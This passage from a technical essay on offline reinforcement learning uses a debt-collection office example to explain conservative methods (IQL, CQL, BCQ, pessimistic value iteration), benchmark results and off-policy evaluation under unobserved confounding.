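IQL turns its values into a policy in a further step that imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by $\exp(\eta\,(Q - V))$ so that better actions count for more. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes the parameter written here as $\eta$ as moving the policy between the behaviour policy and the greedy one. In the example, $\eta = 0.1$ changes the staff's 60, 30 and 10 percent to 15, 34 and 51 percent. The notice stays at zero because it has no rows in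 the record to weight.

The expectile is still in common use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents IQL as evidence that offline learning can improve on the record without maximising over unsupported actions. *HOFLON* (2025), on start-ups and changeovers in industrial plants, lists IQL among existing approaches. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), which pairs offline learning with a newer kind of generative policy, gives 0.7 as the typical expectile level and takes the lower of two estimates of $Q$ as an extra precaution. It calls the high expectile "more conservative" than a simple average, which is backwards, because the expectile (31.4) is higher than the average (27.5). The expectile is conservative only compared with a maximum over all actions.

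The 2025 paper on goal-related experience also lists another way to extract the policy. A network searches for actions with a high $Q$, and a penalty keeps it close to the recorded ones. This search evaluates actions outside the record, so an analyst who combines it with IQL can still end up with a policy that follows a bad extrapolation, even though IQL learned its values for letters, calls and deductions without evaluating such actions.

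### Subtracting an uncertainty penalty

Pessimistic value iteration works backwards from the last decision, like ordinary value iteration, but subtracts a margin of error from every estimate before taking the maximum. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, write the step for decision $h$ as

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T}\big[\hat V_{h+1}(s')\big] - \Gamma_h(s,a)$$

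and then cut the result off at zero from below and at the largest possible return from above. The penalty $\Gamma_h$ must be an uncertainty quantifier, which means that with high probability it exceeds the error of the estimate for all states and actions at once.

In a table, the penalty for an action is a constant $b$ divided by the square root of the number of rows that record it. With $b = 100$, the penalty is 4.1 for letters, 5.8 for calls and 10 for deductions, which lowers their estimates to 15.9, 29.2 and 40. The formula is undefined for an action with no rows, so its penalty must be set by convention. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses the penalty for a single row. The notice, which has no rows, therefore loses 100, and even a starting estimate of 65 falls to −35 before any cut-off. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation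 Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) studies single decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, and gives an unseen action an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. The unseen action can then never score higher than a recorded action whose penalty is below 1.

The guarantee for a single decision takes one line. Let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest penalised estimate and $a^*$ the truly best one. Then

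$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \;\ge\; r(a^*) - 2\,\Gamma(a^*)$$

The outer inequalities hold because $\Gamma$ exceeds the estimation error, and the middle one because $\hat a$ won the comparison. The penalty of the chosen action drops out. The loss depends only on how well the record covers the best action, and badly covered rivals do no harm, whereas in the optimiser's curse a single badly covered rival can do most of it. For a sequence of $H$ decisions, Jin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

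$$2 \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h, a_h)\big]$$

where the average runs over the situations the best policy $\pi^*$ would meet. For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

If wage deductions are the best action, the office loses at most 2 × 10 = 20 per case. If sending notices to the neighbours would really bring in 80, the best policy sends them, and the bound becomes 200. No policy here could lose that much, so the theorem then puts no useful limit on the loss from missing the best policy.

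The table treats each action as a separate thing. With features, the penalty can behave very differently. In the linear setting Jin and colleagues use

$$\Gamma(s,a) = b \sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda^{-1} \phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda = I + \sum_{\text{rows}} \phi\,\phi^\top$$

where $\phi$ is the list of features. Let the features be a constant and the severity score, so that the model is the straight line from before. With $b = 100$ again, the 1,000 rows give a penalty of 7.7 for the deduction and only 12.2 for the notice. The penalised values are 42.3 and 52.8, and the pessimistic program tells the neighbours. It would take a $b$ of about 340 to stop it.

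The proof is sound under its assumption that the value is linear in severity. In that case, letters, calls and deductions carry information about notices, and a small penalty is correct. But analysts cannot use the record to test that assumption, because other curves fit the same three averages. An uncertainty penalty covers only the uncertainty that remains once the analyst has chosen a model, so a method described as "pessimistic" may still choose untried actions.

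### When the record misses the best policy

Rashidinejad and colleagues sum up coverage in one number. For a policy $\pi$, the single-policy concentrability coefficient $C^\pi$ is the smallest number that satisfies

$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^{\pi} \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

The left-hand side is the coverage ratio from the first section, where $\mu$ is now the distribution that generated the rows. In the example, $C^\pi$ is 1 for the staff's own mix, 1.67 for a policy of always sending letters, 10 for always ordering deductions, and infinite for any policy that ever sends a notice. $C^*$ is the coefficient of the best policy. Earlier theory often required one bound on $C^\pi$ that held for every policy, which is impossible in the example because of the notice.

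For their version of pessimistic value iteration, with $S$ states, $N$ rows and rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the expected loss against the best policy is at most on the order of

$$\min\left( \frac{1}{1-\gamma},\; \sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5 N}} \right)$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Four times as many rows halve the second expression, and a $C^*$ ten times as large calls for ten times as many rows.

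When $C^*$ is infinite, the second expression is infinite for every $N$, and the bound becomes $1/(1-\gamma)$. Total discounted reward can never exceed that value, so the bound is uninformative. A better algorithm would not help, because the matching lower bound, which holds for discount factors of at least 0.5, also rises to a constant fraction of $1/(1-\gamma)$ as $C^*$ grows. For any algorithm and any number of rows, there is some problem in which the algorithm loses that much. In Rawat's bus engine example, $C^*$ was infinite because the data had no row for the replacement that the best policy needs.

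The office cannot tell from its 1,000 cases whether $C^*$ is infinite, because they don't show how much telling the neighbours would bring in. If it would bring in 30, the best policy orders deductions and $C^*$ is 10. If it would bring in 80, the best policy tells the neighbours and $C^*$ is infinite.

Even then, the same argument gives a guarantee relative to any comparison policy with a finite coefficient. Given enough rows, the office can therefore expect a pessimistic policy to do nearly as well as the best policy built from letters, calls and deductions, but it has no assurance about how far that is from the best policy of all. This weaker guarantee may be what the office wants if it would never send a notice anyway, though the mathematics does not take that into account.

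### The reward in the theorems

Every guarantee above concerns the recorded reward. The theorems refer to states, actions, rewards, probabilities and counts, but not to norms of conduct. If the staff had told the neighbours 600 times and never sent a letter, and had collected the same sums, every bound would keep its value and telling the neighbours would have the smallest penalty.

The terms "safe" and "compliant" can mislead because they have technical meanings here. Kumar and colleagues call their policy a "safe" improvement, meaning that its return falls short of the staff's by no more than $\zeta$. Jin and colleagues require the dataset to be "compliant", meaning that rewards and next states in the record follow the same probabilities as in the real process, given the recorded state and action. This condition does not concern whether anyone's conduct was acceptable. A dataset violates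 it if, for example, clerks held off because a debtor sounded ill and the record omits the illness.

A lower bound on the money a policy collects can also exceed the policy's value once harm is subtracted. In the CQL table, the policy's estimated value is 34.4, below the 36.5 it collects. If each wage deduction also does unrecorded harm worth 10, the policy's full value is 36.5 − 0.4 × 10 = 32.5, which is below the estimate of 34.4.

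When their measure of coverage works, conservative methods produce a policy that rarely takes actions the staff never took. Whether that makes the policy acceptable depends on why the staff acted as they did.

### Choosing how conservative to be

The table shows what each method does with the 1,000 cases at three strengths. Each cell gives the percentages of letters, calls and deductions. The figures assume exact frequencies and averages and a separate penalty for each action, so the share of notices is always zero.

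| Method and setting | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ, threshold $\tau$ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Pessimistic value iteration, $b$ = 100, 500, 1,000 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| CQL, $\alpha$ = 0.5, 15, 1,000 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 45 / 37.5 / 17.5 | 60 / 30 / 10 |
| IQL, $\eta$ = 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 15 / 34 / 51 | 60 / 30 / 10 |

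All four methods order deductions when the conservatism setting is weak. When it is strong, CQL and IQL return to the staff's mix of actions and collect about 27.5 per case. BCQ and pessimistic value iteration settle on the staff's most common action, the letter, and collect 20, which is less than the staff collected. More caution can therefore make a policy worse than the one it was meant to improve.

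The right strength of penalty depends on how good the staff's recorded decisions were. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove this for a single repeated decision. If the best action makes up more than half the record, choosing the most common action works very well, and its expected loss shrinks exponentially with the number of rows. If the best action is rarer than that, the same rule can fail completely, and a mild penalty does much better. No single strength achieves the best possible rate in both cases. When there are several states, they prove that one setting is close to optimal for one-off decisions however good the staff were, and they conjecture the same for sequences of decisions. These results concern rates and leave constants open, so an office with 1,000 cases still has to choose the strength itself.

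The formulas don't supply a value for the penalty strength. The condition on CQL's $\alpha$ contains constants that depend on how variable the unknown rewards and transitions are, and the scale $b$ in the linear version of pessimistic value iteration contains a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaces the penalty strength with a tolerance for how far the policy may move from past behaviour. This tolerance is easier to interpret, but somebody still has to choose it.

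Researchers choose these values by trial and error. Kostrikov and colleagues use $\kappa = 0.9$ and $\eta = 10$ for simulated mazes, 0.7 and 3 for simulated walking, and 0.7 and 0.5 for kitchen tasks and a robotic hand. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), setting IQL's expectile too high cut the total score by 16.2 percent. Researchers can discover such a mistake in minutes with a simulator, but the office would have to send real letters and order real deductions to discover it.

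Without a simulator, the analyst has to rank candidate policies using the same record they were trained on. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022) studies this selection problem on small datasets, and its search for BCQ alone covers 27 combinations of three thresholds, three network sizes and three training lengths. The highest thresholds leave the least data to learn from. The lowest produce policies that rely on rare actions, and the value of those policies is the hardest to estimate from the record. In the example, the choice between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3 depends on whether wage deductions really collect 50. The office has 100 cases from which to estimate this, and the clerks chose those cases for reasons they may not have recorded.

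## Simulations and benchmarks where the right answer is known

In a simulator, a researcher can run a learned policy, measure its reward and repeat the test as often as necessary. If the simulated problem is small enough, the researcher can also calculate the best possible policy and report every result as a share of that policy's reward. The debt collection office can do neither, because its 1,000 cases will never show how much a notice to the neighbours would have brought in. The clearest measurements of how much damage extrapolation error does and how much conservative methods help therefore come from simulated robots and markets.

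### Learners that did worse than their own data

In the 2019 experiments that introduced the term "extrapolation error", Fujimoto and colleagues trained a standard learner, DDPG, on three datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward without falling. The first contained all the data from another DDPG program's million training steps, with heavy random noise added to its actions so that the data would cover many situations. The second was the shared stream of data from the two-program comparison described earlier. The third contained a million steps by a fully trained expert.

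In all three cases, the learner did much worse than the policy that had produced the data. The failure on the expert data is the most striking, because a program that copied the recorded actions would have hopped well. The learner extrapolated high values for actions the expert never took and soon chose them, and its value estimates grew without limit. Its estimates were also unstable on the noisy dataset, so variety in the data did not fix the problem.

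Fujimoto and colleagues then tested BCQ, their own conservative method, on the same data and on a fourth dataset from an erratic expert policy, which acted at random 30 percent of the time and had noise added to its other actions. With a single set of settings, BCQ matched or beat the policy that produced the data in every case. Plain imitation did better than BCQ on the clean expert data but poorly on the erratic expert's data, where BCQ clearly beat the expert. How much a conservative method improves on imitation therefore depends on how good the recorded decisions were.

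### A shop with thirty units to sell

The pricing simulation in Rawat's survey is closer to the decisions an institution makes. A retailer has 30 units of a perishable product and 20 periods in which to sell them. In each period it sets a price $p$ from 1 to 10 in whole numbers. The number of customers who want a unit is random, with an average of

$$\lambda_d\, e^{-0.15\,p}$$

The base rate $\lambda_d$ is 1.5, 3, 5 or 8, depending on the state of the market, which stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.6. The reward is sales revenue minus 2 for every unit unsold at the end.

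The retailer's past pricing was sensible, with a usual price for each market state (5, 7, 8 or 9, rising with demand), and most actual prices were within 2 of it. In 15 percent of periods the retailer picked one of the ten prices at random. The record covers 500 selling seasons, or at most 10,000 rows, but there are 24,800 combinations of stock level, market state, period and price, so more than half are missing. Some could never occur because every season starts with full stock. But in every situation the retailer could reach, the random periods gave each of the ten prices at least a 1.5 percent chance, so all ten are inside the support and none of the gaps comes from the retailer ruling out a price.

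Rawat trained each method with 20 random seeds, ran the learned policies for 1,000 seasons and compared their results with the exact optimum of 192.41 per season. He then repeated the experiment with past prices that were 90 percent random.

| Method | Earnings per season | Share of the optimum | Share when past prices were 90% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 186.28 | 96.8% | 95–97% |
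| CQL | 178.08 | 92.6% | about 92% |
| BCQ | 177.05 | 92.0% | 25.6% |
| IQL | 176.67 | 91.8% | about 92% |
| Fitted Q-iteration (no protection) | 47.48 | 24.7% | 17–27% |

Fitted Q-iteration takes the maximum over all ten prices in each of its 200 updates, so inflated values could repeatedly spread back to earlier periods. The learned policy earned only 47, whereas a policy that charged 10 in every situation earned 169.27 in an earlier version of the experiment, by selling about 19 units. Lower prices sell at least as many units, so the learned policy must have charged less than 4 on average, which is below the retailer's usual price in every market state.

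Rawat deliberately ran fitted Q-iteration without a target network, a slowly updated copy of the value network that steadies training, but gave one to CQL and IQL. CQL turned out to need it. The collapse, and the gap between 25 and 92 percent, therefore come partly from this design choice and not only from a lack of conservatism.

Rawat's version of IQL learns its values from recorded prices only, but then chooses the price with the highest estimated value among all ten, as fitted Q-iteration does. It can therefore choose a price that has no data in that situation. It still earned 91.8 percent, so a bad estimate in the final choice seems to do little harm here. Most of fitted Q-iteration's loss probably comes from feeding the maximum back through the updates.

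Imitation did best of the five because the retailer was already close to optimal. In this simulation, imitation means charging the most common price for each situation, which also removes most of the random pricing. The conservative methods can choose other prices, and some of those choices are mistakes. BCQ, for instance, chooses among several common prices using its value estimates, and sometimes picks a slightly worse one. Rawat tried four penalty strengths for CQL, from 0.1 to 5, and kept the weakest because stronger ones pushed the policy back to the retailer's own choice in most situations. The differences between CQL, BCQ and IQL are within the simulation's random error, so the three can't be ranked. Two methods that instead predict an action from the situation and a target return scored 97.0 and 96.3 percent, about level with imitation.

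BCQ falls to 25.6 percent because its threshold depends on how common each price is relative to the most common one. When 15 percent of past prices are random, a price far from the usual one is roughly a twentieth as common, and BCQ excludes it. When 90 percent are random, even the rarest price is more than half as common as the usual one, so every price passes and BCQ becomes equivalent to the unprotected learner. Imitation avoids this drop because the usual price is still slightly more common than the others, and CQL and IQL avoid it because they do not use a threshold. BCQ's protection therefore depends on an office's staff having set prices consistently.

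The results also depend on the reward. When Rawat raised the cost of a leftover unit from 2 to 10, every method fell to between 48 and 53 percent of the optimum. Avoiding that cost requires low clearance prices near the deadline, which the retailer seldom charged. Caution about the historical data could not make up for this mismatch between the retailer's past pricing and the new reward.

### Actions at the edge of the permitted range

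In the pricing simulation, the unprotected learner drifted towards prices the retailer rarely charged. The robot experiments in *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* show a similar drift with continuous actions. The value-maximising actions were close to the largest possible size, while the recorded actions were well below it. Layer normalisation, commonly used to keep a network's outputs within bounds, reduced the average size of the value-maximising actions by at most one percentage point.

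That study's remedy, an algorithm called PARS, has two parts. It multiplies the rewards by a large factor and uses layer normalisation. Together, these make the network treat actions outside the data as less similar to those inside. PARS also assigns the lowest possible value to impossible actions, typically motor commands 100 to 1,000 times beyond the robot's limits, so that estimated values decrease outside the data. When the penalised commands were too close to the permitted range, they distorted the values of permitted actions and performance fell. On two datasets from the largest maze, which a simulated four-legged robot has to cross, PARS scored 66.4 and 51.4 out of 100, while the best of ten earlier methods scored 22.4 and 14.2.

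The same thing could happen with any amount an institution sets, such as a fine, bail or a wage deduction. Suppose the office treats the share of wages it withholds as a continuous action. Clerks have withheld between 5 and 15 percent, larger deductions have brought in more money, and the software accepts anything up to 100 percent. If the fitted value is still rising at 15 percent, it will tend to keep rising beyond that, and the program will withhold everything. If a program sets several such amounts at once, an upward trend in any one of them is enough to produce an extreme decision.

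The comparison with robots is limited, though, because "infeasible" in the study means that the robot cannot perform the action in any situation, and an engineer knows that limit from the hardware. An office can withhold all of somebody's wages and tell the neighbours. To penalise those actions, the analyst would have to mark them as off limits, which requires already knowing the norm. Telling the neighbours also has no natural place on a severity scale, and was at severity 4 only because the analyst put it there.

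For the robot, a motor command at full strength may also be the best way to hop, and such an extreme action is a problem only if its estimated value is wrong. But taking a month's wages from a debtor harms them even if the office predicted exactly how much money it would collect.

### Benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare methods on shared datasets, each with a simulator that scores the learned policy. D4RL is the long-standing collection of these datasets. Its robot-walking scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert, as *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) explains.

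Some of these scores are good evidence that a program can do better than the behavior in its record. It can combine the better parts of mediocre attempts, provided the record contains them. One Hopper dataset contains a robot's attempts up to the point where it had become mediocre, and PARS scored 103.1 on it, slightly above the expert. On records of purely random movement, none of the eleven methods in the PARS comparison scored above 32 for any of the three walking robots.

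By 2024 the best methods had largely exhausted D4RL, according to *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026), which uses a harder collection called OGBench. Newer methods have made large gains there, although these are uneven:

| Task | New method in 2026 | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Large maze, one task | 98 | 48 |
| Giant maze, two tasks | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Robot arm with two cubes, four tasks | 97, 82, 93, 25 | 27, 1, 0, 0 |

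The maze scores come from *Preserve Support, Not Correspondence* (2026) and use the new method's default setting. An older method, ReBRAC, scored 27 and 16 on the giant maze tasks. The cube scores come from *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026). Plain imitation scored 0 on the large maze task, so its success in the pricing simulation depended heavily on the retailer already pricing well.

A program can also score well without explicit conservatism. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) train a program on many simulated versions of the world that all agree with the recorded data. Across 33 datasets, it performed about as well as the leading conservative methods, and it set new best scores on seven. It did particularly well when the recorded decisions were poor.

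The simplest example from Ni and colleagues shows where their program's advantage comes from. A gambler can pull one of two levers, but the record contains only pulls of the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, a conservative program always pulls the first lever. Their program briefly tries the second lever after it is deployed, and keeps pulling that lever if it pays more. In the office example, the second lever corresponds to the notice to the employer and neighbours, and the program would learn how well the notice works by sending some.

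High scores are also weaker evidence about offline use than they seem, because researchers often choose a method's settings by testing them in the simulator. In *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier papers usually report performance after an unlimited number of these trials. They limited and counted the trials, and found that no method did well on all nine of their datasets. ReBRAC scored highest at some number of trials on five datasets, and IQL did on four.

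A few extra trials could make the choice worse. Some Hopper policies performed worse on average than others, but their best runs were better. When each policy was run only once, testing more candidates made it more likely that one of these policies would be chosen. The office would face the same problem if it tested each candidate policy on a handful of debtors.

The practice has continued in *Retimed Bellman Flows*, which reports its new method's cube scores using the best-scoring version from each training run. Only someone with a simulator could identify that version. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers often evaluate under different protocols, which also makes papers difficult to compare.

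The benchmark most like an institution's files gives the least encouraging results. *NeoRL* criticized earlier datasets as too rich and exploratory, because safety rules in many real systems forbid running a policy just to gather varied data. *NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) added seven simulated tasks with delayed effects, outside disturbances and narrow data from cautious control systems, and found that current methods often struggle to beat the policy that collected the data. The method in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) scored best on four of the seven datasets and had the highest total. Its strongest rival was TD3+BC, a simple method from 2021 that adds an imitation term to an ordinary learner, and five years of more elaborate methods had improved results much less on narrow data than on mazes.

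### What the simulator leaves out

Customers in the pricing simulation respond only to the current price and the state of the market. They do not remember last week's price or avoid a shop that charges more when people need the product most, so a policy that exploited a shortage would get full credit for the extra revenue.

Real people also adapt to the rule. Rawat describes a separate model in which buyers know how a seller sets prices and misreport their characteristics to get a lower price. A seller that treats the reports as true keeps losing money at a steady rate, however much data it gathers. A simulator can include this behaviour only if someone has anticipated it and written an equation for it.

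A designer simulating the notice to the neighbours would have to guess how many debtors would pay, how many would lose their jobs and how many would move away, because the office's record contains no basis for those numbers. A policy's score would depend on these guesses, and more runs of the simulator would only measure their consequences more precisely.

The designer also decides what counts as success. A score of 97 percent in the pricing simulation means only that the policy earned 97 percent of the best possible revenue after accounting for leftover stock. Some benchmarks add cost labels, and some experiments deliberately train on a wrong reward, but the designer still defines the right answer.

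Nobody inside a simulation can dispute that decision, so a benchmark score cannot reflect the objections that might arise in a real office. A clerk might refuse to send the notice, or a debtor might complain to a regulator about it, and either may be the first sign that an action is unacceptable.

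## Evaluating a new policy when the reasons for past decisions went unrecorded

Without a simulator, the debt collection office has to use decisions its clerks made under a different policy to estimate what a new one would earn. This is off-policy evaluation, and it requires two assumptions. The record must cover the actions that the new policy would take, and it must contain every factor that influenced both a past decision and its outcome. An analyst can partly check the first assumption against the record, but not the second. The second fails when an unrecorded factor, such as the debtor's illness, causes confounding.

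### Three estimators

Importance weighting keeps the recorded outcomes and changes how much each one counts. If the new policy would take an action twice as often as the clerks did, each row with that action counts double. For single decisions and $n$ rows, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{IW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_\beta(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i$$

For the same 1,000 cases, the new policy from the CQL example changes the shares of letters, calls and deductions from 60, 30 and 10 percent to 30, 30 and 40 percent, so the weights are 0.5, 1 and 4. The estimate is 0.6 × 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 1 × 35 + 0.1 × 4 × 50 = 36.5 per case.

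The second estimator fits a model $\hat Q(s,a)$ of the outcome and averages its predictions over the actions the new policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{OM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_i)\,\hat Q(s_i,a)$$

This also gives 36.5 if the model reproduces the three averages. If the model wrongly predicts 60 for a deduction, the estimate rises to 40.5.

A doubly robust estimator starts from the model and uses importance weights to correct its errors:

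$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V_{\text{OM}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_\beta(a_i \mid s_i)}\big(r_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)$$

Recorded deductions bring in 10 less than the faulty model predicts. They make up a tenth of the rows and have a weight of 4, so the correction is 0.1 × 4 × (−10) = −4, which brings the estimate back to 36.5. If instead the model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors in the brackets average zero, so the correction does too. The estimator is therefore right on average if either the model or the weights are right.

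An estimator that is right on average can still produce a single estimate that is far off. Rawat tested the doubly robust estimator in a simulation of visits to families over 16 decisions. It had no statistically detectable bias when one of its two inputs was wrong, and was too high by 1.7 on average when both were wrong. But when only the behaviour policy's probabilities were wrong, its typical error was 6.4, compared with 0.8 when both inputs were right.

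Importance weighting is much harder for sequences of decisions, because the weight of a whole case is the product of the weights of its decisions. In a version of Rawat's bus engine example, the recorded manager tosses a coin in each of four periods to decide whether to replace the engine, while the new policy always keeps a good engine and replaces a worn one. Only one of twelve recorded histories matches the new policy in all four periods. It gets a weight of 16, the other eleven get zero, and the estimate is 2.97 instead of the true 2.05.

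In the family simulation, the variance of these products of weights grows from 2.8 over four decisions to about 5.8 billion over 64. One remedy is to weight each state by the ratio of the time the new policy would spend there to the time the old policy spent there, which avoids multiplying weights along the whole history. The variance of these ratios is only 6.3 at 64 decisions. This method relies on the Markov property, which a hidden factor can break.

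### An action with no past probability

Importance weighting relies on multiplying and dividing by the behaviour policy's probability:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) = \sum_a \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}\,Q(s,a)$$

If the new policy might send a notice to the employer and neighbours, which the old policy never did, the fraction for that action has a zero in the denominator, and no finite weight can make up for the missing outcomes. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, therefore assumes that the new policy takes an action only where the old policy had some chance of taking it.

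The software may give no warning when this assumption fails. It computes weights only for actions that appear in the rows, so it never attempts the division by zero. Consider a policy that orders deductions in 80 percent of cases and sends notices in the other 20 percent:

| Estimator | Estimated value per case | Value it gives a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 40 | 0 |
| Importance weighting, with the weights rescaled to average 1 | 50 | 50, like a deduction |
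| Outcome model (the straight line from before) | 53 | 65 |
| Doubly robust, with the same line | 53 | 65 |

The policy is worth 46 if a notice really brings in 30, and 56 if it brings in 80. The doubly robust correction cannot help, because it uses only the errors on recorded actions. The analyst can still see that something is missing, because the unscaled weights average 0.8 instead of 1.

If the record contained a single notice, the weight would be finite, but the estimate still would not be useful. For a policy of always sending notices, that row would have a weight of 1,000, and the estimate would equal what that one debtor paid.

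### What the clerk saw

The second assumption can fail even for actions the office routinely takes. Suppose a new group of debtors look identical in the record, but half of them have spare cash. A wage deduction brings in 100 from each debtor with spare cash and nothing from the others, whose wages are already committed. Clerks can usually tell from a phone call who has cash, but the record has no column for it. They order deductions for 60 percent of the debtors with cash and 30 percent of those without.

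Of 1,000 debtors, 300 with cash and 150 without get a deduction. The 450 deductions bring in 30,000, an average of 66.7 each. But if the office ordered a deduction for everyone, it would collect 100 from half of them and nothing from the rest, an average of 50.

All three estimators give 66.7. In the record, the probability of a deduction is 45 percent, so importance weighting multiplies each recorded deduction by 1/0.45. The outcome model predicts the recorded average, which leaves the doubly robust estimator no error to correct. The correct weights, 1/0.6 for debtors with cash and 1/0.3 for those without, would give 50, but the analyst cannot tell the two groups apart. With ten times as many rows, the estimates would vary less but still center on 66.7.

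To see what this does to a decision, suppose the clerks put everyone else on an instalment plan, which brings in 55 from any debtor:

| Policy | Estimate from the record | What the office would collect |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks' own decisions | 60.25 | 60.25 |
| Instalment plan for everyone | 55 | 55 |
| Wage deduction for everyone | 66.7 | 50 |

The office would expect to gain more than 6 per debtor by switching to deductions, but would lose more than 10 instead. Deductions looked good because the clerks had largely kept them for people who could pay, and the new policy would end that selection. No policy that relies on this record can match the clerks, because the record doesn't show who has cash.

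Conservative methods offer little protection against this bias. With 450 rows and the same scale as before ($b = 100$), pessimistic value iteration subtracts only about 4.7 from the deduction's estimate, which is 16.7 too high. Its penalty covers sampling error, which is very small here. Rarely used actions are still especially prone to this kind of bias, because staff who use an action in one case in twenty, rather than in every case, can save it for the cases where it works best.

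Discretion can also make an action look worse than it is. In Rawat's family simulation, counsellors visit the families with the greatest need more often. In a regression that leaves out need, visits appear harmful, so the resulting policy is to make none. That policy achieves 81 percent of the best possible value, while visiting every family achieves 94 percent. The simulation records each family's need, so an analyst can correct the mistake by including it in the regression.

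The same correction would work for the debtors if the record included spare cash. The analyst could estimate the deduction's result separately for each group and average the two by their shares of all debtors, which gives 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. Rawat shows how much a missing column can matter over many decisions, using a version of the bus engine example in which a hidden grade affects both how fast the engine wears and whether the manager keeps it. Leaving out the grade gives an estimated value of 4.74 for a good engine instead of 5.34, while including it reduces the error to about 0.01.

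Experienced people often make decisions for reasons that go unrecorded. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) points out that doctors rely on how a patient looks and what the patient says, little of which reaches the medical record in a usable form. It adds that even automated systems in technology companies depend on features that nobody logs.

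A hidden reason for a decision causes confounding only if it is also related to the outcome. For example, a clerk's habit of ordering more deductions on Mondays does not bias the estimate if it has nothing to do with the debtors. If anything, the habit helps the analyst, because it acts a little like a random experiment.

### How much a hidden factor could change the answer

An analyst who cannot measure the hidden factor can still assume a limit on its influence and calculate the best and worst results that this limit allows. This is sensitivity analysis. A common version, from the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, limits how far the hidden factor can shift the odds of a decision. For two values $u$ and $u'$ of the hidden factor and two actions $a$ and $a'$, Namkoong and colleagues write the limit as

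$$\frac{\pi_\beta(a \mid s,u)}{\pi_\beta(a' \mid s,u)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\beta(a' \mid s,u')}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s,u')} \le \Gamma$$

At $\Gamma = 1$ the hidden factor does not affect the decision. In the example, the odds of a deduction are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for debtors with cash and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for those without, so $\Gamma$ is the ratio of the two, 3.5.

Averaged over all 1,000 debtors, the 450 recorded deductions contribute 30 per debtor whatever the hidden factor is, so only the results for the other 550 are uncertain. Recorded deductions succeeded twice as often as they failed, which gives odds of 2. If the hidden factor can multiply or divide the odds by at most 3.5, the odds of success among the other debtors lie between 2/3.5 and 2 × 3.5. Their success rate is therefore between 36.4 and 87.5 percent, and ordering a deduction for everyone would bring in between 50 and 78.1 per debtor.

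| Assumed limit $\Gamma$ | Lowest value of deductions for everyone | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 57.5 | 74.0 |
| 3.5 | 50.0 | 78.1 |
| 10 | 39.2 | 82.4 |
| no limit | 30.0 | 85.0 |

At $\Gamma = 2$ the interval misses the true value of 50 because the assumed limit is too low. The interval in the last row requires no limit, only the knowledge that a deduction brings in between 0 and 100, but it is too wide to help the office choose between deductions and the plan. The notice has no recorded outcomes, so an interval of this kind would cover every amount that a notice could bring in.

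The office can't determine the right value of $\Gamma$ from the record because, as Taufiq notes, it can be impossible to check such limits with observational data alone. Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the people who made the decisions, and also reporting the value of $\Gamma$ at which the conclusion changes. Here, the lower end of the interval falls below the plan's 55 once $\Gamma$ passes 2.4. The office could ask its clerks whether what they hear on the phone shifts the odds of a deduction by a factor of more than 2.4. If it might, the record doesn't justify the switch.

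A cruder way to get bounds is to divide and multiply the whole estimate by $\Gamma$. In the example this gives an interval from 19 to 233, although no deduction can bring in more than 100. The lower end is also below 30, the lower bound that holds without any limit on the hidden factor. How an analyst calculates the bounds can therefore matter as much as the limit on the hidden factor.

### Tighter bounds for a single decision

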